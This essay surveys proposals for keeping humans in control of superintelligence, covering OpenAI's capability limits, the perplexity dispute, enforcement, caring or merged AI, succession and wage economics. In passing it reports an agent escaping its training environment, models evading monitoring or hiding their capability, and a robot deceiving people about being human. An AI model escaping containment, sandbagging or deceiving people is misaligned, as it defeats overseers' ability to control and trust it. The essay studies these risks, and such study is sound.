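In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, company heads Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how far superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may exceed people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. One of their reasons is that even perfectly aligned AI that is "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

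This view treats competition between AI companies as the first of Carlsmith's problems, a race that all the companies would like to slow down. Some evidence supports this. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports OpenAI's account of a pause in September, when the company stopped training and testing its strongest models because an agent had escaped from its closed training environment. OpenAI says that the pause hurt its competitive position. A shared rule would have imposed the same delay on its rivals.

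But the statement doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. In a short commentary on the statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh on a first proposal, but he is right that the statement doesn't yet bind anyone.

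A capability limit would also do little about Carlsmith's second problem. A million agents just below the limit could still compete for customers and computing power, and those that put everything into growth would still grow faster than the others. The limit would mainly give people time to learn to recognise such agents.

### The dispute over perplexity

Limiting competition requires a way to measure what is being limited. Eight days before the statement, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that companies compare models by how well they predict text, and published OpenAI's own scores as a first step.

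Language models read text in chunks called tokens. After each one, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that did come next, then

loss = the average of −ln(*p*), and perplexity = e^loss.

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. If it improves to one in two, its perplexity falls to 2. Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns by predicting huge amounts of text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks such as solving problems or writing code, and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well.

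In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's equivalent figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

A limit on loss doesn't account for what a model gains from reinforcement learning. The Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) gives Kaplan's figures for several OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a combined measure of capability and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

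Companies could also easily cheat by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the finished model is just as capable. A limit on pretraining alone would push them to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds, citing Anthropic's response, that companies held at a limit could use the time to find better training methods and be ready to advance quickly when the limit loosened.

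The first objection has support from outside Anthropic. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had already warned that laws in the United States, Europe, Britain and China assumed AI would become more capable through larger-scale pretraining, just as companies were turning to models that reason for longer before they answer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all the progress came from later stages of training.

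Mowshowitz also points out that scores from different companies are hard to compare, partly because their models divide text differently. Suppose two models each give a sentence a probability of one in 1,048,576. If the first splits it into ten tokens and the second into twenty, the first has a perplexity of 4 and the second has a perplexity of 2, even though they predicted the sentence equally well. He still considers the measure useful for tracking one company's models over time.

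Kaplan would track three things alongside loss: the overall capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to what people fear, but they are easier to dispute, and a model that is good at evading monitoring might also be good at looking weaker than it is. The two companies' positions are closer than the dispute suggests, since Pachocki had proposed using loss together with other measurements. Kaplan's objections are a strong argument against relying on loss alone, but a much weaker argument against publishing it.

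Aguirre's cap on computing power has a similar difficulty. Computing power is easier to measure than intelligence, because chips are physical objects that somebody has to make, house and power. But a METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz thinks that a very large part of the acceleration in AI research comes from using computing power more efficiently. To keep stopping the same systems, regulators would have to lower the cap every time somebody found a more efficient way to train them.

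### Whether states could enforce a limit

An agreement among American companies would do little if companies elsewhere ignored it. An international agreement would require each government to believe that the others were complying, but the more they complied, the more a country could gain by cheating. If every other country stops at a threshold, one that secretly crosses it may get the only superintelligence in the world. The gain from cheating, *g* in the lake's formula, would then be very large, so deterrence would require either an excellent chance of catching the cheat or a penalty that even a country with a superintelligence would fear.

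Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that stopping superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this was not guaranteed to work. Their reasons included the falling cost of building it and the growing number of organisations trying, and both still apply. OpenAI's 2026 proposal is less demanding because its limits would rise, and a country may find it easier to wait at a threshold for two years than to give up superintelligence forever.

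Inspectors have the best chance of enforcing a limit while frontier training needs huge data centres full of chips that only a few companies can make. Governments could count those chips and inspect the buildings without watching ordinary people. If training later becomes cheap enough for a small firm to do in a rented office, inspectors would have to watch that office too to enforce the same limit, and eventually everyone who owns a powerful computer. The tyranny that Carlsmith fears could come about through a series of sensible extensions to a rule that first covered only a few dozen buildings.

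Those who run the limit would gain a great deal of power from the start. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in ...* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Altman worried that a handful of companies or people might end up controlling AI while nobody else had a say. An agreement in which the leading companies choose the threshold, measure their own models and decide when to loosen the rule would bring that outcome closer. Those companies would also benefit if the threshold kept out new competitors. It would help to have an outside body do the measuring, to publish the results, and to set a date on which each limit expires unless legislatures renew it. An expiry date makes tyranny less likely, but it also gives the companies that would gain most from ending the limit a regular chance to lobby against renewal.

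## The views that humans should rely on caring AI systems, merge with them or give way

People who favor limits on AI assume that humans can stay independent of it as long as the rules hold. Some writers doubt that anyone can stay independent of far more capable minds for long. They ask what kind of dependence would be acceptable, and a few conclude that people should be content to be replaced.

### Care between unequals

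Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave the other keynote at the July 2025 workshop where Carlsmith spoke. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, Ngo expects future beings to differ enormously in intelligence and power, and he argued for "healthy asymmetric" relationships between them, like those between parents and children. A three-year-old can't earn money, enforce a contract or win a fight, but is often the best-protected person in the house.

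Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has made a similar idea famous. As Rogelberg (2025) reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’*, Hinton regards a mother and her baby as the only model of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. TechCentral.ie quotes him as preferring AI mothers to AI assistants because "you can't fire your mother". Presumably nobody could fire a superintelligence either, so it would need a reason other than fear of dismissal to behave well, and people would have no way to remove it if it treated them badly.

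The care would have to last through many generations of AI systems, each helping to build the next. Hinton thinks most caring systems would keep the instinct to care because they wouldn't want people to die. This is a good argument when the changes are deliberate. A mother offered a pill that would make her indifferent to her daughter would refuse it, because she knows what would happen to her daughter. For the same reason, an AI that cared about people would try to build successors that care too.

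A caring AI system could still make mistakes, and its successors might not keep its care for people. If each generation has a 1% chance of losing that care, the chance that it survives *n* generations is 0.99^*n*. With two generations a year, that is about 37% after 50 years. If the chance of failure is 0.1% per generation, the care has a 90% chance of lasting 50 years but only a 37% chance of lasting 500. Several independent lineages could check one another, and repairing nine failures in ten would cut the failure rate from 1% to 0.1%. These checks would help much less if all the lineages shared the same flaw.

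Natural selection also favoured parental care in humans, because parents who neglected their babies tended to leave fewer descendants. An AI lineage that neglects people has fewer successors only if people still decide which systems to copy, and competition may even favour neglect. According to Entrepreneur, Hinton said he didn't know how to build the instinct into AI, only that researchers must try.

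*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* considers what could go wrong if developers based an AI's motives on human social instincts. The system might care about the wrong set of beings. Its honesty and helpfulness might depend on a balance of power that wouldn't exist between a superintelligence and people. If it also had long-term goals, those might gradually displace its kinder motives. The best counterexample to the worry about power is that parents love babies, who have no power, although grandparents, neighbours and courts can also step in when parents fail a child.

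### What say the weaker party would have

A baby controls her mother mainly by crying, which evolution has made very hard for the mother to ignore. Crying gets the baby attention but doesn't let her refuse a vaccination or choose where the family lives. Children have so little control only until they grow up, but people in the care of AI would probably fall further behind their guardians every year.

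The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer explores the problem through imagined memoirs of humans who become aligned with ants. By alignment he means that the humans do what the ants would want, by the ants' own concepts, rather than what humans would consider good care. The same difference could arise when an AI looks after a person. An 80-year-old man might want to stay in his mountain village, three hours from a hospital. A guardian that followed his concepts would fly in a nurse, while one that followed its own would move him to a flat beside the hospital, and perhaps talk to him so skilfully that he was soon glad to have moved. The second guardian would be hard to catch, because the man would say he was happy.

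*⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care* describes the default future as one in which AI is the gardener and humanity is the garden. Drawing on care ethics, a tradition that starts from relationships and process, it accepts that humans and AI are unequal but argues that AI should not be the gardener.

Relying on caring AI systems might work like legal guardianship. When a court appoints a guardian for an adult who can't manage her own affairs, the guardian has to report to the court, and she or her relatives can ask for a replacement. This works because the court is stronger than the guardian. Only other AI systems could be strong enough to discipline an AI guardian, so people would need several independent guardians and a real right to switch between them. They would also want some decisions that no guardian could take over, such as whether to have children.

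Schaeffer (2025), in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, noted that an audience member asked how love and care would get started. Ngo replied that an earlier version of his vision had been an aristocracy in which only the wishes of the more capable agents counted. He said that combining it with modern egalitarianism was new ground and needed a lot of work.

He wants to try this because obedient AI has a serious problem of its own. *Aligning to Virtues* argues that an AI that obeys its user can be told to do almost unlimited harm to other people, so people will fight over who controls it. An AI with a good character could refuse to help a dictator, but it could also refuse its owner, so people would give up some influence under guardianship to make tyranny harder. If the AIs kept caring, people would survive and probably flourish, but they would have influence only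 as far as their guardians chose to listen.

### How two lineages become one

If humans and AI merged, neither could do well without the other, which might make care unnecessary. The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggested in 2025 that the two could become a single "evolutionary individual". Their precedent, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), is the fusion of two microbes that produced the complex cells of all plants and animals. One microbe became the nucleus, which holds most of the cell's genetic information, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes.

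An evolutionary individual is a unit that natural selection acts on as a whole. Such units differ from one another, reproduce, and have offspring that resemble them. Two partners become one individual when the pair does all this as a unit, and each partner then loses much of its independence. For example, a mitochondrion can't leave a struggling cell for a better one, so in the long run it does well only if the cell does.

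*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) describes an experiment that shows how selection on pairs can work. Researchers filled 60 small wells with equal numbers of red and green bacteria, which were identical except that the green ones grew slightly faster. Every 48 hours they discarded the communities in half of the wells and used each remaining community to start two new ones. When they chose which half to discard at random, green had taken over every community after 35 rounds, but both colours survived when they kept the communities closest to an even mix.

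Humans are in roughly the position of the red bacteria. The experiment is encouraging because a partner that would lose in open competition survived once selection acted on the pair. But the researchers had to keep doing the selecting. Rainey expects that over time the partners would evolve ways of staying together without outside help. Theoretical models support him, but the experiment didn't show this.

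For people, he imagines a law that requires everyone to have an AI device and to copy its contents to a new device for each child. Families would then pass on an AI along with their genes, and pairs of people and AIs that worked well together would leave more pairs like themselves. He points out that parents already give their children old phones with the apps still on them.

### Whether humans and AI meet the conditions

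Present-day humans and AI systems are a long way from this. A child uses much the same assistant as her classmates, and its maker replaces the model long before she has children. Little of what her parents' assistant learned reaches her. Humans and their assistants also don't share a fate. The assistant of a childless woman can spread just as widely as that of a mother of five, and if the company goes bankrupt, both women can switch to another.

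*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) therefore distinguishes AI that only changes which people thrive from AI that reproduces together with people. A central system that advises everybody could transform human evolution without joining with people to form a new individual. AI lineages that copied themselves could form lasting partnerships with people, much as microbes did, or families could inherit AI, as in Rainey's earlier proposal.

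He also describes a route through business, which could be much faster because a company doesn't need 25 years to mature. Companies don't normally reproduce, but if one stored its routines, knowledge and training methods in a portable AI system, a copy of that system could start a similar company elsewhere and recruit new staff. Competition would then favour the combinations of business and AI that copied themselves most reliably, without employees needing to have children. Rainey thinks such companies would probably select and keep people according to how well they followed the AI's routines. Bownds (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, suggests that whole cultures, each combined with its own AI, might compete in a similar way.

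None of this is a forecast. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* presents the 2026 paper as a way to recognise such a transition if one occurs.

### Whether the human part would be worth its cost

Hochberg says that a merger would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since many great transitions reduced the autonomy of the parts but produced more complex and stable wholes. People would be the parts in this merger, so they could lose some autonomy even if the whole became more stable. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025), he and Rainey want people to steer the process to keep their agency. Rainey's later, gloomier paper warns that humans could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate, and that having created AI would not protect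 them.

Even calling humans "essential" may be too hopeful. In Rainey and Hochberg's sketch, humans would supply reproduction and energy while AI handled information. But AI can copy itself as a file, power stations already supply its energy, and robots may eventually build more robots. A human partner who adds $80,000 a year and costs $50,000 could lose their place once a machine can add the same amount for $1,000.

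Biology has an example of this too. In 2016 researchers described *Monocercomonoides*, a gut microbe that has no mitochondria, although its ancestors did. It seems to have acquired bacterial genes that did the one job it still needed mitochondria for. Such total loss is rare, since nearly all complex cells have kept their mitochondria or some remnant of them, but nobody was trying to design a replacement for mitochondria in those cells.

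A law could keep the human part in place, for instance by letting an AI copy itself only together with a person. The government would then do what the researchers did when they kept choosing mixed communities. Such a law would give great power to whoever decided what passes from parent to child. Rainey worries that a state or a religious group could use that power to spread algorithms that push people towards its own goals.

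A successful merger might not be good for the people inside it either. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, asks what more it would take for a human–AI composite to be one mind as well as one evolutionary individual. If it weren't one mind, we could no more infer its members' happiness from its success than a worker bee's happiness from a full honey store. Merger would preserve human survival for as long as the human part was needed, but it wouldn't guarantee influence or flourishing.

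### Augmentation and uploading

People might also try to keep up with AI by augmenting their bodies and brains, for example with implants or genetic engineering. Ngo doesn't expect biological humans to stay in charge forever and hopes that augmented humans will be among their successors. Augmentation would preserve human influence if the person still made the decisions. But as the implants improved, the brain would become the slow part of the system, like the human manager in a firm that would fall behind if it waited for their approval.

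Uploading would replace the brain altogether by copying a mind into a computer, as in Hanson's emulations. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined a robot surgeon that simulates a thin layer of a patient's brain, lets the patient compare the simulation with the original, and then removes the layer. It repeats this until the skull is empty. The patient never notices a change, which Moravec took as a reason to think the person survives. Others would say the surgery gradually kills the patient and leaves an accurate copy.

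Uploads wouldn't need food or clean air, so they would take far fewer resources to protect than bodies. They would still have to compete with AI that didn't have a human's need for sleep, company and a sense of purpose. Uploads could edit out those needs one at a time, but after enough edits it would be hard to say that a human had survived.

### The case for giving way

Moravec regarded intelligent machines as humanity's children and thought people should be glad to see them outgrow their parents. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, has argued since 2023 that people should prepare for succession to AI and not resist it. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he reasoned that no single authority runs the world, that researchers will work out how intelligence functions and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will tend to gain resources and power over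 time. In his view, people can choose whether to be horrified by their successors or proud of them.

Succession gives up the survival of humans, and with it their influence and flourishing, except for whatever their successors inherit. Its defenders reply that what matters is whether minds flourish, whatever they are made of. *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), by the philosopher Derek Shiller, argues that people would have a strong moral reason to make way for artificial beings if those beings could live much better lives than humans. Hanson adds that our biological descendants will also hold values we would find strange, and few people think this entitles us to control them.

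Sutton argues mostly about what will happen, and much less about whether people should welcome it. The first step of his argument also describes a political fact that could change, since governments might agree on limits. And the beings that gain the most power needn't be the ones most worth having, since a power-maximising agent would be very good at gaining power whether or not it had any other merit.

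It would also be very hard to check whether an AI is worthy of taking humanity's place, because nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in AI. If people gave way to AIs that weren't conscious, no one would be left to notice the mistake.

The comparison with children leaves out consent. Parents usually choose to have children, and decent children don't force their parents out of their home. More than eight billion people have not agreed to be replaced, and most would surely object. Moravec imagined a gentler version, with a comfortable retirement for humans, but even a gradual decline would need the agreement of people who want grandchildren.

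Some people would object even if the successors were certain to be happier. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that we have reason to keep a valuable thing even when we could replace it with something somewhat more valuable. Most people wouldn't swap their own child for a happier one, and it isn't obvious that refusing is a moral mistake.

Worthy successors also wouldn't need humans to disappear. Wiblin's point that AI systems would lose little by leaving Earth to people applies here too, since the planet receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. Shiller's argument supports letting better minds exist, but offers them very little reason to take Earth from people.

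## Will the economy still need human workers and buyers?

AI systems would lose little by leaving Earth to people, but people would still need an income, and most adults live on wages. Duvenaud thinks that being needed has also limited how badly rulers treat people. Anyone who expects ordinary markets to keep a place for humans must therefore show that somebody will still want to buy human work, or at least sell to human customers, once AI can do nearly everything more cheaply.

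### Comparative advantage and its limit

The usual reason for optimism is comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo used in 1817 to explain trade between countries. Suppose an AI agent and a woman named Ana can both write reports and settle customer complaints.

| | Reports per hour | Complaints per hour | Reports given up per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent | 100 | 50 | 2 |
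| Ana | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |

The agent is better than Ana at both writing reports and settling complaints, but its lead is much smaller in complaints. If Ana spends an hour settling five complaints, the agent saves six minutes, which it can use to write ten reports. Ana could have written only one report in that hour, so any payment worth between one and ten reports leaves both sides better off.

This works because there is only one agent. If the company can start another copy whenever it likes, Ana's hour saves it six minutes of computing and nothing else. In general,

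*w* ≤ *r* × *a*,

where *w* is her hourly wage, *r* is the price of running an agent for an hour, and *a* is the number of agent-hours that would replace one hour of her work. If an agent costs $10 an hour, nobody will pay Ana more than $1. If computing then becomes ten times cheaper, her limit is 10 cents. Comparative advantage still holds, since there is always something she can sell, but it never promised that the price would cover her food.

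Cheaper computing does lower some of the prices Ana pays. When the price of an agent-hour falls from $10 to $1, the price of a report falls from 10 cents to 1 cent, so an hour of her work still buys ten reports even though her wage has fallen from $1 to 10 cents. But her lower wage buys less of anything that computing doesn't make cheaper, above all land. If her room costs $8 a day, each day's rent takes eight hours of work at the old wage and eighty at the new one.

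In the interview with Patel, Imas recalls that Ricardo first expected machines to benefit everybody through lower prices, then decided that they would destroy jobs and cause unrest. Machines did destroy those jobs, but people spent what they saved on other things, especially services. Two centuries later, the share of Americans of prime working age who have a job is close to its record. This history is a good reason to distrust forecasts based only on counting the jobs machines can do, but it is less reassuring about AI that could learn the new jobs as quickly as the old ones.

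### Why the labour share could fall to zero

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what the limit on wages would mean for a whole economy. He assumes that AI can do every kind of work given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. Some work might need so much computing that people remain cheaper. He applies the same reasoning to work that people value for its human touch. A machine therapist might need an enormous amount of computing to make up for not being human, but he thinks some amount would be enough.

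Restrepo divides work according to whether growth depends on it. Bottleneck work is essential, meaning that output can't keep growing unless the economy does more of this work or the work's value rises without limit. His likely examples include producing energy and food, advancing science and keeping order. Supplementary work is inessential, because the economy can keep growing while the amount of this work stays fixed and its price stays within bounds. This might include crafts, hospitality, customer support and the work of judges, and he suspects it also includes academic economics.

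People can't keep bottleneck work to themselves. Suppose only humans can run power stations. If computing power grows and the number of operators doesn't, each additional operator becomes more valuable, until it is worth using a great deal of computing to replace one. Comparative advantage doesn't prevent this. The AI economy would be like a very large country trading with a small one. The large country may have to produce both goods itself, and its costs then set the prices.

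If all work is bottleneck work, output eventually becomes

*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + *H*),

where *Q* is the economy's computing power, *H* is the computing power it would take to replace all human work, and *A* is the output from one unit of computing. Before AGI, people and machines multiply each other's output, so more machines make each worker more valuable. Afterwards they only add to it. A worker whose job would take *h* units of computing to replace earns *A* × *h*, however large the economy becomes.

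Supplementary work that people still do pays less than what it would cost to automate, since companies would automate it if it paid more. People would keep these jobs because workers were plentiful and their wages were low.

The labour share in the formula is *H* / (*Q* + *H*). Workers receive half of all income if *Q* equals *H*, but only 1% if *Q* grows to 99 times *H*, even though nobody's pay has fallen. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second for a human brain and about 10^21 for all the world's computers. By these estimates, 8.3 billion brains still have at least 80,000 times as much computing power as the machines. If machine computing doubled every year, it would catch up in 16 to 23 years, and the labour share would soon be roughly halving every year. Machines would reach that point sooner if AI could do a job with less computing than a brain uses.

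Restrepo also argues that total wages would end up no lower than in a world without AGI. In a competitive economy, if workers could earn more by moving to a town that bans AI and producing what they used to, they would already have moved. So their wages outside must be at least as high as what they could earn there.

The argument holds only if computing and human skill are the sole scarce resources. A real town would also need fields and copper, and would have to outbid data centres for them. Restrepo accepts this, but replies that the total of wages and land rents would still rise, and that people own the land too. This is true of people as a group, but a tenant would pay the higher rent without receiving any of it.

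### How wages could collapse before automation is complete

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, are more worried about wages. In their model, automation takes over tasks in order from the simplest to the most complex. Each advance pushes wages up by making the economy more productive, but also pushes them down by crowding workers into fewer tasks. For a given stock of machines, wages first rise and then fall as automation advances.

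Labour stays scarce only while the automated share of tasks is below

*K* / (*K* + *L*),

where *K* is the amount of capital and *L* the amount of labour, in comparable units. If there is ten times as much capital as labour, the threshold is about 91%. In Korinek and Suh's example with that ratio, wages start to plunge when machines can do about 83% of tasks, and they lose about 85% of their value. People would still be the only ones able to do a sixth of all tasks when the fall began.

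More investment raises the threshold, so the outcome depends on how fast automation advances relative to the building of new capital. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios.

| Scenario | Speed of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year | They keep rising, roughly in line with output |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
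| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail of hard ones remains | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In Korinek and Suh's model, the economy grows by 18% a year after full automation, while wages stay flat. The starting values in the simulations imply that workers end up earning about 64% less than at the beginning. The apparent conflict with Restrepo comes from different baselines. Restrepo compares wages after AGI with wages in an economy that has no computing power. Korinek and Suh begin with an economy like today's, where workers already earn more because machines do many of the other tasks. In their model, full automation brings wages back to what workers would earn with no machines. So Restrepo may be right that wages have a floor,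 but that floor may be far below what workers earn today.

Scarce land or minerals make the outlook for wages worse. If they account for 10% of output, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and labour stops being scarce after about 25 years. Automated research would make both workers and machines more productive, and Korinek and Suh find that this could start wages rising again.

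A government could also hold automation back. In the baseline AGI scenario, wages then grow steadily instead of collapsing, but the country eventually gives up almost all of the output it could have had. A country seems unlikely to do that for long while its rivals automate freely.

### What changes when AI agents can work together

A list of tasks leaves out teamwork. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) add companies to the analysis in *Organizing Intelligence*, the working paper behind their essay on when AGI transforms the economy. Their example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. A coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. Because the product needs both skills, a coder working alone has a combined score of only 1.8, while a balanced team scores 5. So AI can be better than the average person and still do worse than a well-chosen team.

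What limits the size of a team is its members' ability to coordinate. In the example, the best size is

*m* = 1.75 / (1 − *c*) − 1,

where *c* measures coordination. Coders and writers have a *c* of 0.75, which gives a best size of six. At 0.95 it would be 34, and at 0.99 it would be 174. Once *c* passes 1, a bigger firm is always more productive, and a single AI company can take over a large market. AI agents might reach that point because copies of one model can share their work without losing anything in a handover. They are still bad at it. In benchmark tests that Imas and colleagues cite, teams of AI agents failed at between 41% and 87% of their tasks.

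The model gives these wages, on a scale where running one copy of the AI costs 1:

| | Coders and writers | Coordinators |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.15 | 2.41 |
| AI about as good as the average person | 2.90 | 1.30 |
| AI better than everyone at coding and writing, but no better at coordinating | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Coders and writers lose 91% of their pay between the first row and the last, yet they still have jobs. They accept such low pay because the model assumes that a person who stays out of work gets only 0.25. When Imas and colleagues raise that figure to 1, people can lose their jobs. In one version, all twelve coders and writers have work until the AI's coordination reaches about 0.85, and then none do. In another, where people and AI share a company, human jobs disappear gradually.

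This suggests that the same loss of value could cause poverty in one country and unemployment in another, depending on the lowest wage people can afford to accept. In the model, the specialists keep some work in a small market that a giant company can't exploit, even when AI beats every human at everything. But Imas and colleagues stop at the point where AI has just become that good, and they don't claim the jobs would survive further progress.

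### Work that people want from other people

The best case for lasting human work is that customers will sometimes pay for the person as well as the result. Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, argues that richer people want more things whose value comes from relationships, status or exclusivity. He thinks the obvious examples, dancers and singers, are misleading. AI could do the insurance forms and phone calls that take up much of a doctor's day, and patients might still pay extra for a human to tell them the diagnosis and support them afterwards. Many ordinary jobs could survive in this reduced form.

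Imas has some evidence from an experiment with real money, in which people paid much more for a unique art print when they believed a person, rather than AI, had made it. When they heard that there were 500 copies, they valued the human print much less but the AI print the same. People seem to have been paying for a connection with the artist, which copies weakened. If that is right, a few stars can't satisfy everyone's demand for human work, which is good for employment. But a print is a very small part of anyone's budget, and Imas says that nobody has collected the data to show in how many jobs people would value a human connection this way.

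The preference might not last either. Korinek and Suh call work that society keeps for humans "nostalgic jobs", and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. Keeping enough of these jobs could hold wages up. But if AI judges were plainly fairer than human ones, it would be hard to justify sending a defendant to a human judge. A robot priest might also pass for human by making a few mistakes on purpose.

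Trammell, who took part in the same interview with Patel, thinks that if people soon have all the machine-made goods they want, they will spend most of any extra income on one another, and the labour share could even rise. But he thinks it more likely that machines will keep offering them new things to buy. A Mongolian economist long ago might have predicted that people with enough yurts, yogurt and horses would spend the rest of their money on singers, but people found many other things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending.

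Either way, Carlsmith's point about priests and poets still applies: their customers need money. Suppose people receive *P* dollars from property or the state and spend a fraction *s* of every dollar they get on other people's services. The rest goes on machine-made goods and, as Patel points out, doesn't come back, because machines have no wish to be served coffee by a human. Total wages are then

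*W* = *P* × *s* / (1 − *s*).

If *P* is $100 and *s* is 30%, people earn about $43 from one another. If *s* is 50%, they earn $100. If *P* is zero, they earn nothing, however much they prefer human service. Two neighbours without property could still cut each other's hair, but neither could use the proceeds to buy food from a machine-run farm. Human services can spread money among people who already have some, so this defence of human work depends on people having a secure income from outside work.

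### An economy without human buyers

Many people find it reassuring that companies need customers. The argument is that if automation left everyone poor, nobody could buy what the machines produced, and automation would have to stop.

Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, shows why the economy may not always need human workers and buyers. Economists normally call spending on people consumption and spending on machines investment, but Korinek describes humans and machines in the same terms. Both supply work, and both use resources that maintain them, improve them or increase their numbers. A power company can sell electricity to a chip factory, which sells chips to a robot maker, which sells robots to the power company. All three can grow without selling to households. Korinek concludes that an economy "of the machines by the machines for the machines" is possible,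 and that the machines wouldn't need to be conscious.

Still, somebody has to decide to keep investing. Companies today build factories largely because their human owners expect to spend the profits one day. An economy would stop serving human buyers only if the owners never wanted to spend, or if AI agents controlled their own resources and used them to grow, as Carlsmith's power-maximising agents would. Korinek's argument rules out a technical obstacle to such an economy, but it doesn't show that anyone would choose to build one.

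Machines needn't be bad for people in this model. If they are productive enough, adding more of them lets the economy support more humans too. The danger is that machines could outbid people for scarce land and energy, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, published by Darden, the business school where Korinek taught, reports his warning that artificially enhanced humans could push ordinary people below subsistence in the same way. Korinek suggests regular payments or property reserved for humans as possible defences, along with trying to steer technology in a better direction.

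### What happened to the horses

Working horses are the clearest real case of the limit on Ana's wage. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and trucks had taken over their work. The economic historian Gregory Clark noted in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that there was always some wage at which working horses could have kept their jobs, but that wage no longer paid for their feed.

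The analogy between people and horses fails in several ways. Horses owned nothing and couldn't vote for pensions. Their numbers fell because owners stopped breeding them and sent many to slaughter, whereas people decide for themselves whether to have children. Imas adds that a farmer cared only about getting the field ploughed, while a patient may care whether a human delivers the diagnosis.

The later history of horses makes that last difference less comforting. America has several million horses again, and people keep most of them because they enjoy riding or simply like horses. But this market is much smaller than the old market for working horses, and it depends entirely on owners who have money to spare. Humans have a better chance mainly because they start out as the owners.

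### The evidence so far

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents' work on real, paid freelance projects is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

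That is a very large change in thirteen months, but an agent that fails on more than half of its projects still needs somebody to check its work. Freelance projects are also unusually easy to hand over, because the client has already written down what they want and can judge the result in isolation. Much of an ordinary job is working out what needs doing and getting colleagues to agree, and the index provides little evidence about that.

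The evidence from jobs is less clear. According to Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that America has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Employers mostly cut back on hiring rather than dismissing people. This hurts those looking for a first job and is easy to miss in the news.

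The researchers call AI a possible cause, and it probably explains some of the recent gap. It is a poor explanation for the start of the gap, because AI could do very little office work unaided in April 2023. Higher interest rates or a correction after the pandemic hiring boom would have had similar effects. The estimate of the gap's size also assumes that the old trend would have continued.

Labour's share of income has fallen too. The International Business Times reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) that employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. Their share for the whole of 2026 may be below half for the first time since records began in 1929. This measure is lower than the usual 60% figure partly because it excludes self-employed earnings. Imas warns that accounting changes can produce an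 apparent decline, and high profits during an investment boom can lower the share even if machines haven't replaced any workers.

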